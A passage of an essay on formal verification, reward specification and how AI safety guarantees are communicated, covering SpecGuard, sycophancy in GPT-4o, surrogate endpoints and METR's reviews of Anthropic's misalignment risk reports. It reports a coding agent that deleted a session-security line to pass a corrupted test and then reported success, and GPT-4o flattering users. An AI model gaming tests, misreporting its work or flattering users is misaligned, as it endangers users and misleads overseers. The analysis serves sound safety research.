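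A proof checker comes close to the best case. Lean, a widely used one, has a small core program that checks every step of a proof. If the purpose is to find out whether a theorem is true, any proof the core accepts will do, whoever or whatever wrote it. The checker can be much simpler than the search for a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for a checker. A reward program built on such a checker must also reject proofs that add axioms, since otherwise a model could add the theorem itself as an axiom.

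The formal statement may still not mean what the mathematician had in mind. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, which one can state as "for every n there is a p such that p > n and p is prime". Suppose someone instead writes "for every n there is a p such that if p > n, then p is prime". This has a trivial proof. Take p = n, and the condition holds because p > n is false. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but it doesn't prove Euclid's theorem. A mathematician can catch the mistake by reading the one-line statement, however long the proof is. Checking takes longer when the statement relies on many unfamiliar definitions.

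*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) applies the same idea to small programs. It used AI to write formal specifications for 187 competition-style programming tasks that already had human-written ones. For 180 of them (96%), Lean checked a proof that the two specifications are equivalent. Such a proof is easy to interpret because it means both versions allow exactly the same behaviour, but the AI's version is still correct only if the human version is.

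### Tests that contradict the task

Everyday software rarely has a reference specification. A developer usually describes a change in ordinary language, and the code is accepted if it passes a set of tests. Coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code on their own, often work towards passing those tests. If a test contradicts the description, code that follows the description can't pass it.

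Biyani and Dvijotham describe an agent that worked on a website's login code with one corrupted test. The task required it to keep a line that resets the session identifier, which protects users from session hijacking. The agent deleted the line and reported that all tests passed.

Their system, SpecGuard, looks for such contradictions before an agent starts work:

1. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, without seeing the tests, and writes a Lean specification of the intended behaviour.
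2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them.
3. A third agent connects the two, and Lean checks a proof that no program can satisfy both.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in public software projects, after altering the tests to contradict the descriptions. They compared it with a simpler method, in which a language model examines the task five times and the majority verdict counts. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model for both, the results were:

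| | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Certified the conflict in Lean | 51.1% | – |
| Reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Reported a conflict in an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The paper emphasises that SpecGuard wrongly cleared far fewer tasks than the judge, but the judge found slightly more of the conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's miss rate is low because it answered "inconclusive" on about a third of the tasks. Developers who treat those answers as warnings catch about 92% of the conflicts but also hold back about 24% of the sound tasks. With another model, Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard detected 72.8% of the conflicts.

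SpecGuard's distinctive product is the certificate, which anyone can recheck without trusting the AI that wrote it. But the certificate covers only the Lean translations, not the original description and tests. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 certificates by hand. Lean had correctly accepted the proof in every case, but they judged 52 of the translations faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious.

They also traced the causes of 99 wrong verdicts. The step that connects the specification to the tests caused 69% of them, a wrong or overly narrow specification caused 20%, and a mistranslated test caused 8%. Proof checking caused none. As in Fonseca and colleagues' study, most of the errors occurred where a proved part connected to an unproved one.

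SpecGuard was less successful outside the benchmark. On 22 genuine conflicts from public projects, it reported nine and certified eight of those. It wrongly cleared one conflict and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

### Checking a specification

SpecGuard takes the task description as correct, but descriptions are often ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The request could mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears twice, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A formal specification can encode only one of these meanings, and only the user knows which is right.

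Lahiri proposes two measures of a specification's quality. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Similarly, a useful yes-or-no reward should pass good responses and fail bad ones. Both measures can be estimated from a few examples of inputs with correct outputs, by checking whether the specification accepts each correct output and rejects altered versions of it.

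In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It requires that every element of the result appears in both lists and that none repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct result, [2, 3], and rejects [2, 3, 5]. But it also accepts [2], and it accepts an empty list for any input. The fix is to require that an element is in the result if and only if it appears in both lists.

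Every correct program passes the faulty specification, so restricting a model to programs that pass would not by itself reduce the share of correct ones. The danger comes from combining this restriction with another reward, such as one for speed. A program that always returns an empty list is very fast, and a strong enough tilt towards speed would favour it.

Someone still has to supply the correct examples that these measures depend on. TiCoder tries to make this easier by finding inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asking the user which output is right. For example, if the task is to find the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], it asks whether the answer should be [2, 2]. A user who says no has made clear that repeats don't count. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time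 with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the improvement is large.

### A deployed reward that was wrong

Conversation is much harder to specify than a list function. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

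According to that account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the false assumption was that responses people rate highly serve them well.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

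OpenAI changed GPT-4o by training rather than with a provably faithful sampler, and the model had no formal guarantee about its behaviour, so no proof failed. The episode shows only that designers can fail to recognise before release that the reward they are using is wrong.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs to cover more than the match between a program and its target. They propose a family of approaches that they call Guaranteed Safe AI, with three components:

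- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is E, and the safety specification is closer to R than to S because it can refer to effects in the world. The verifier then has to show that the system's behaviour satisfies the requirement, which a sampler guarantee does not cover. The result still depends on the world model being right, but the assumptions are at least written down, so others can examine them.

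Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The world model therefore has to be extremely accurate for the guarantee to cover a long period.

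The most obvious objection is that the safety specification is the hard part. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this at length, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. Measurable proxies for harm are subject to Goodhart's law. A specification can also be learned from data, but reward learning has the problems described earlier, including the fact that many rewards can fit the same data.

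Their first reply is that nearly every approach to AI safety needs a formal statement of what the system should do, or at least what it should optimise. This is a fair answer to anyone who proposes reward-guided sampling instead, since r̂ is such a statement. It is less convincing against approaches that rely partly on people examining a system's behaviour. For example, OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o that no existing metric covered, though OpenAI did not act on what they noticed.

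The second reply is that progress in AI will make good specifications easier to write. AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates differ. Work on small programs gives this some support. TiCoder finds cases where candidate programs differ, and SpecGuard's specifications almost always matched the human ones on competition-style tasks. But SpecGuard's results on real software projects were often inconclusive, and neither system has been tried on a concept like harmful advice.

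Andrew Dickson raises a different objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that even with a good specification, nobody could collect enough accurate data about the physical world, such as the state of a human body, to prove strong claims about it. He also doubts that advanced AI will remove this obstacle in time to help. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to a similar argument by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Their response is a good reason to state assumptions explicitly, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees would be strong enough to be useful.

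The proposal looks most practical for narrow tasks. One of its examples is translating a program into another language, where the original program can serve as most of the specification because the new one should behave the same way. Another is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, which is far easier to write than a definition of harm, but biologists would still have to decide whether the list covers everything dangerous.

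## What readers understand, and how to state a guarantee

Writing assumptions down helps only if readers understand them. No published experiment seems to have tested what people understand from a safety guarantee for an AI system. The closest evidence comes from privacy technology, where companies describe a mathematical guarantee to customers who will never read the proof, and from medicine, where researchers have run randomised trials on the wording of abstracts and news stories.

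### What people expect from a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person in a database. The definition compares two databases that differ in one person's record. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S, first database) ≤ exp(ε) · P(output in S, second database) + δ.

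Algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise. If ε and δ are small, the published figures would look much the same whatever any one person's salary was.

The definition doesn't specify who adds the noise. In the local model, each person's own device adds it before sending anything, so the organisation never holds the true record. In the central model, the organisation collects the true records and adds noise only to what it publishes. Both count as differential privacy, but a hacker who breaks into the database finds true salaries only in the central model.

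Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, tested what people understand from the descriptions of differential privacy they are likely to see. They collected 76 descriptions (36 from industry, 30 from news media and 10 from academic work) and sorted them into six themes. They wrote a representative sentence for five of the themes and quoted an academic work for the technical theme. One sentence calls differential privacy "the gold standard in data privacy and protection", and another promises that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". Neither the six sentences nor most of the 76 descriptions distinguished the local model from the central model.

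The 1,208 respondents were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They imagined sharing either their salary with a pay transparency project or their medical records with a research non-profit. Each read one of the six sentences, except the control group, which read no description. All respondents then judged whether six kinds of leak could happen. The table gives results for two of the sentences. An odds ratio above 1 means that readers of the sentence were more likely than the control group to think they were protected, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

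| Possible leak | Prevented in the local model | Prevented in the central model | Odds ratio, "almost no risk" | Odds ratio, "gold standard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker breaks in | Yes | No | 2.58* | 1.94* |
| Police obtain a court order | Yes | No | 1.86* | 1.10 |
| The organisation itself sees the record | Yes | No | 1.43 | 1.13 |
| A data analyst sees the record | Yes | No | 2.46* | 1.71 |
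| Published graphs reveal it | Yes | Yes | 2.40* | 1.64* |
| The organisation shares the data | Yes | No | 2.27* | 1.68 |

To see what 2.58 means, suppose 20% of people with no description think a hacker could not learn their salary. After reading the "almost no risk" sentence, about 39% would think so. In a typical central system they would be wrong. Overall, respondents were right about fewer than half of the leaks if the system was local and about half if it was central. ("I don't know" did not count as right, so part of this is admitted ignorance.)

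The technical sentence still raised the odds of feeling safe from a data analyst by a factor of 2.30 and from data sharing by a factor of 1.90, although central systems typically protect against neither.

Cummings and colleagues asked 1,216 people in a separate survey which leaks they would want to understand before sharing anything. About 60% chose sharing with third parties, and only 41% chose published graphs, the one leak both models prevent. People did respond to plain statements about a leak they cared about. Among those worried about hackers, being told there was no risk nearly tripled the odds of agreeing to share, compared with being told the risk was higher than that of a bank account breach. None of the six sentences had a significant effect on willingness to share. An earlier study by Xiong and colleagues found such an effect, but it used longer descriptions and excluded people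 who twice failed a comprehension question.

These respondents were imagining a situation and read only a single sentence about privacy, so the odds ratios probably don't carry over to AI papers, but readers of those papers can probably misunderstand a guarantee in the same way. The privacy descriptions left out a fact that determines what the guarantee protects against, and readers filled the gap with their own expectations. For a sampler, the corresponding fact is which reward defines the target and who supplied it.

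Many descriptions also leave out ε. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that ε can range from zero (perfect privacy) to infinity (no privacy). At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 1.1. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. A company could call both systems differentially private. β has a similar role in a sampler guarantee because it limits how far a bounded reward can move the output from the reference model.

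Nanayakkara and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tested several explanations of ε on 963 people. Some participants read the odds of an outcome with and without their data, and others saw examples of the algorithm's outputs. The odds worked better than the examples, and better than existing descriptions that omit ε. *To share or not to share* (2023) similarly converts ε into natural frequencies, such as 3 people in 100, to ask laypeople what risk they would accept. Sampler papers could describe total variation distance this way too.

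### Favourable wording and expert readers

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a result look better than it was, such as by emphasizing a secondary outcome when the main one showed no significant effect. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 53 of 93 abstracts (57%) of cardiovascular trials whose main result was not statistically significant.

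In 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested how spin affects specialists. They took abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant main results and rewrote them without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinical researchers in oncology to read either an original or a rewritten abstract and rate it from 0 to 10. According to a review, *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, readers of the spun abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, and their interest in reading the full paper 0.77 points higher.

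The effect on perceived benefit is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation judging by the width of the interval. But it occurred among people who read such abstracts professionally and who seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the trial.

Patients and carers appear to be more easily swayed. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar comparison using news stories about drug studies. In each trial, readers of the spun version rated the treatment's chance of helping patients about two points higher on a ten-point scale.

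A spun abstract distracts readers from a disappointing result, whereas an alignment paper that calls its outputs "safe" usually defines the word a few pages later, so a careful reader can find out what it covers. I expect the effect to run in the same direction for readers who stop at the abstract, but the oncology figure is a poor guide to its size.

Adding a caveat seems to do less harm than authors fear. Bott and colleagues (2019) found that caveats in science news made the research seem more tentative to readers but the stories no less interesting. In another trial published that year, Adams and colleagues worked with nine UK press offices and randomly assigned changes to 312 health press releases. One change was to state explicitly whether the study could show cause and effect. Just over half of the releases got news coverage, whether or not they included this statement. The press offices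 could reject the changes, which weakens the comparison. Journalists also judge press releases differently from how conference reviewers judge papers, so the result is only suggestive for alignment research.

### When a medical proxy was wrong

A proxy reward is closely analogous to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, which is a measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour size instead of survival. Both proxy rewards and surrogate endpoints are quicker and cheaper to measure than the outcomes they replace.

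The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known example of a surrogate measure failing. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. In CAST, patients first took one of the drugs, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed entered the randomised comparison, so all of them had already responded well by the surrogate measure.

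Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. The drugs affected the heartbeat as intended, but they also caused deaths. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Extra beats were a good predictor of death in untreated patients, but this did not show that suppressing them with these drugs would prevent deaths. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, explain that a valid surrogate must correlate with the real outcome across patients, and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict the treatment's effect on the real outcome.

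Many surrogates fail to meet the second standard. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on survival was 0.7 or less for 52% of surrogates, and at least 0.85 for only 23%.

A reward model can fail in the same way. Its accuracy on the reference model's responses is like the patient-to-patient association, and the effect on r* of steering towards a higher r̂ is like the treatment effect. In the earlier example with a good, a mediocre and a flawed response, the proxy had a correlation of 0.92 with the intended reward on the reference model's responses, but strong steering on the proxy halved the intended reward.

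Trial statisticians sometimes calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest change in the surrogate that would let them predict a real benefit. The earlier bound based on correlation gives a similar threshold for a reward. At β = 1 in the example, the average proxy reward must rise by at least 0.20 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement, and it rises by 0.51. At the stronger setting, β = 0.2, the proxy reward rises by 2.4 standard deviations, but the threshold is 2.8, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement.

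The validity of a surrogate measure can also depend on the treatment. A meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants found that lowering blood pressure with drugs reduces strokes and deaths. But Manyara and colleagues caution that this does not establish the same benefit for renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves of the kidneys that also lowers blood pressure. Similarly, a reward model that was valid under best-of-16 may not be valid under a guided sampler that produces responses that best-of-16 almost never would.

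### What CONSORT-Surrogate asks for

CONSORT is a 25-item checklist that medical researchers use for reporting randomised trials. Manyara and colleagues extended it to trials whose main outcome is a surrogate, after about 200 researchers, clinicians, patients, editors and regulators had rated the candidate items. They ask authors to:

- say in the abstract and the introduction that the main outcome is a surrogate, and name the outcome it stands in for;
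- give the practical or scientific reason for using it;
- cite the evidence that it is valid, or say that there is none, both in general and for this treatment, disease and population;
- make clear whether they chose the sample size to detect a change in the surrogate large enough to predict a real benefit;
- report every component if the surrogate is part of a combined outcome;
- interpret the result in light of the surrogate's known validity, and discuss whether the trial was large and long enough to reveal harms;
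- describe any plans to check the finding against the real outcome;
- say whether participants knew before enrolling that the trial would measure a surrogate;
- explain how other researchers can get the data, if the trial collected both outcomes.

Authors who have no evidence that their surrogate is valid can comply with the checklist by saying so, without using a better surrogate or running a different trial. Manyara and colleagues cite a study of trials published in 2005 and 2006, in which only 37 of 109 reports with a surrogate as the main outcome discussed its validity. They found published examples for nearly every checklist item, but not for the one on informing participants, so they adapted an example from a trial protocol.

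### A template for a sampler result

Six short statements would do the same job for a sampler guarantee:

1. *The target.* Name the reference model, the reward and the value of β, and say who supplied the reward and what it learned from. For a bounded reward, also give the largest factor by which the tilt can change the relative odds of two responses.
2. *The sampling error and its assumptions.* Give the bound at the settings used in the experiments, and express what it allows for a rare event as a frequency, such as "up to 21 times in 1,000 instead of once".
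3. *The running code.* Say whether the implementation meets the theorem's assumptions. If the theorem requires 10¹⁸ drafts and the experiments used 16, put the two numbers together.
4. *An independent measure.* Report at least one result from a source that neither steered the sampler nor trained the reward, such as an answer key or human graders.
5. *The reward's error after steering.* Report how often the reward is wrong on the sampler's own outputs, in addition to its accuracy on ordinary text.
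6. *The missing step.* State what would still have to be true for the result to imply safety, in terms of the harm that readers are likely to have in mind.

The first two statements supply what the privacy descriptions left out. The last follows from the work of Cummings and colleagues, who found that people respond to information about the particular leak that worries them, and who advise describing directly how the technology affects that leak.

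The fifth takes less work than it may seem. In the three-response example, grading 100 responses misses the flaw 37% of the time if they come from the reference model, but only 2% if they come from the model steered at β = 1. At β = 0.2, five responses are enough to find it with 99.9% probability. Steering towards a flaw makes it easier to find, provided that the grading doesn't rely on the proxy.

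"Not measured" is an acceptable answer to the fourth and fifth, as it would be under CONSORT-Surrogate. A fixed format makes such blanks easy to spot and papers easy to compare. *We Need a Standard* (2025) takes a similar approach to differential privacy, developing a label with the help of experts.

### Two sentences rewritten

Ji and colleagues write in their abstract that their approach makes language models give safe responses "almost surely, i.e., with a probability approaching one". With the template, the claim could become:

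> An optimal policy for our objective keeps each response's total cost, as scored by a learned cost model, within a set budget with probability one. InferenceGuard approximates this policy by searching among samples, and we have no bound on how often the search fails. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses and 100% of Beaver-7B-v3's within budget. The same cost model guided the search and scored these responses, so the figures do not measure how often people would find the responses harmful.

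This takes about 90 words, which is long for an abstract. One sentence can state the main point: "InferenceGuard searches for responses that stay within a learned cost budget, and 91% to 100% of its responses did so in our tests." The rest can go in the introduction, where "safe" first appears next to medical or legal examples.

Madhow and colleagues offer guarantees "to the ideal aligned model". A fuller version would be:

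> For any bounded reward that the user supplies, we bound the total variation distance between our sampler's output and the pretrained model tilted by that reward. At low temperatures, the bound is informative only if the value estimates are extremely accurate. In a two-dimensional test, our sampler used 5.5 proposals per step and closely matched exact rejection sampling with the same value estimates, which used 69. Both were noticeably off the target. We scored outputs with the same reward that steered them, so our results do not show what happens when that reward is wrong.

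The second version is arguably a better advertisement for the method because it states that the sampler needs about a twelfth as many proposals as the standard approach. That reduction is the paper's real achievement, and the phrase "ideal aligned model" does not convey it.

Neither rewrite includes any evidence about the reward's error after steering. Of the alignment papers discussed earlier, Pandit and colleagues' comes closest to providing it, because experts reviewed responses that the cost model had passed.

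### Objections

Specialists who read a whole paper in their own field probably already take "safe" to mean satisfying a constraint, so they might find all this unnecessary. It is less clear that skimmers do. The oncology researchers in Boutron's trial were specialists, and they came away with a higher opinion of the treatment even though they thought less of the trial. Alignment papers also reach developers choosing a method and officials writing rules, who may not know the convention.

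Researchers could settle much of this by showing machine learning specialists either an original or a rewritten abstract and asking how often people would judge the method's responses harmful. If the paper contains no such measurement, the correct answer is "not reported." The experiment would need about 250 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in oncology.

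Others worry that caveats crowd out the result, which is a real problem in a 200-word abstract. Readers also learn to skip caveats that appear in every paper, such as a warning that a badly specified reward can cause harm, and that is a reason to replace general warnings with particular facts. "The same cost model scored the results" is shorter than most warnings and is true of only some papers. The news trials suggest that readers tolerate such statements well.

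The best-supported objection is that strong words attract readers and funding. The spun cancer abstracts made researchers more interested in reading the full paper, and Qiu and colleagues found that machine learning papers in a more visionary style later received more citations. The news trials are only partly reassuring because they tested the effect of adding a caveat, and an author who follows the template may also have to give up the word "safe". An author who gives it up alone could lose attention to competitors who keep it.

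Conferences and journals can remove that disadvantage by asking every author for the same six statements. Medicine did this with CONSORT, which Manyara and colleagues report has made trial reports more complete. A complete report can still describe a bad reward, but reviewers would at least notice when nobody had checked the reward.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its grounds

A reader can also doubt an argument for safety while believing its conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this when it reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

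Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight numbered claims, with a separate list of limitations. Some claims are about what the models can do, for instance that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about what the models are inclined to do, or how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to prevent harm.

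In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on alignment training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

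That last doubt matters more than it may seem to, because a conclusion may be correct even when the assessment behind it provides little evidence for it. Suppose an assessment returns "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who starts out undecided between the two and hears "low risk" should raise their confidence in low risk only from 50% to 54%.

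The grounds for a conclusion also determine how long it will last. Risk that is low because the models are not very capable may rise with the next model, but risk that is low because training reliably gives models the intended aims is more likely to stay low as capability increases.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it made no redactions.

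METR's other reviews drew the same distinction. In May, METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic report's conclusion about the risk of models automating research, but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

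Readers of sampler papers can make the same distinction. Ji and colleagues' theorem applies equally to Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, so it cannot explain why more of Beaver-7B-v3's responses stayed within budget. Beaver-7B-v3's earlier safety training probably explains much of the difference. A reader could therefore believe that Beaver-7B-v3 with InferenceGuard rarely gives harmful answers to prompts like those in the test because of the model's training and test results, rather than because of the words "almost surely".
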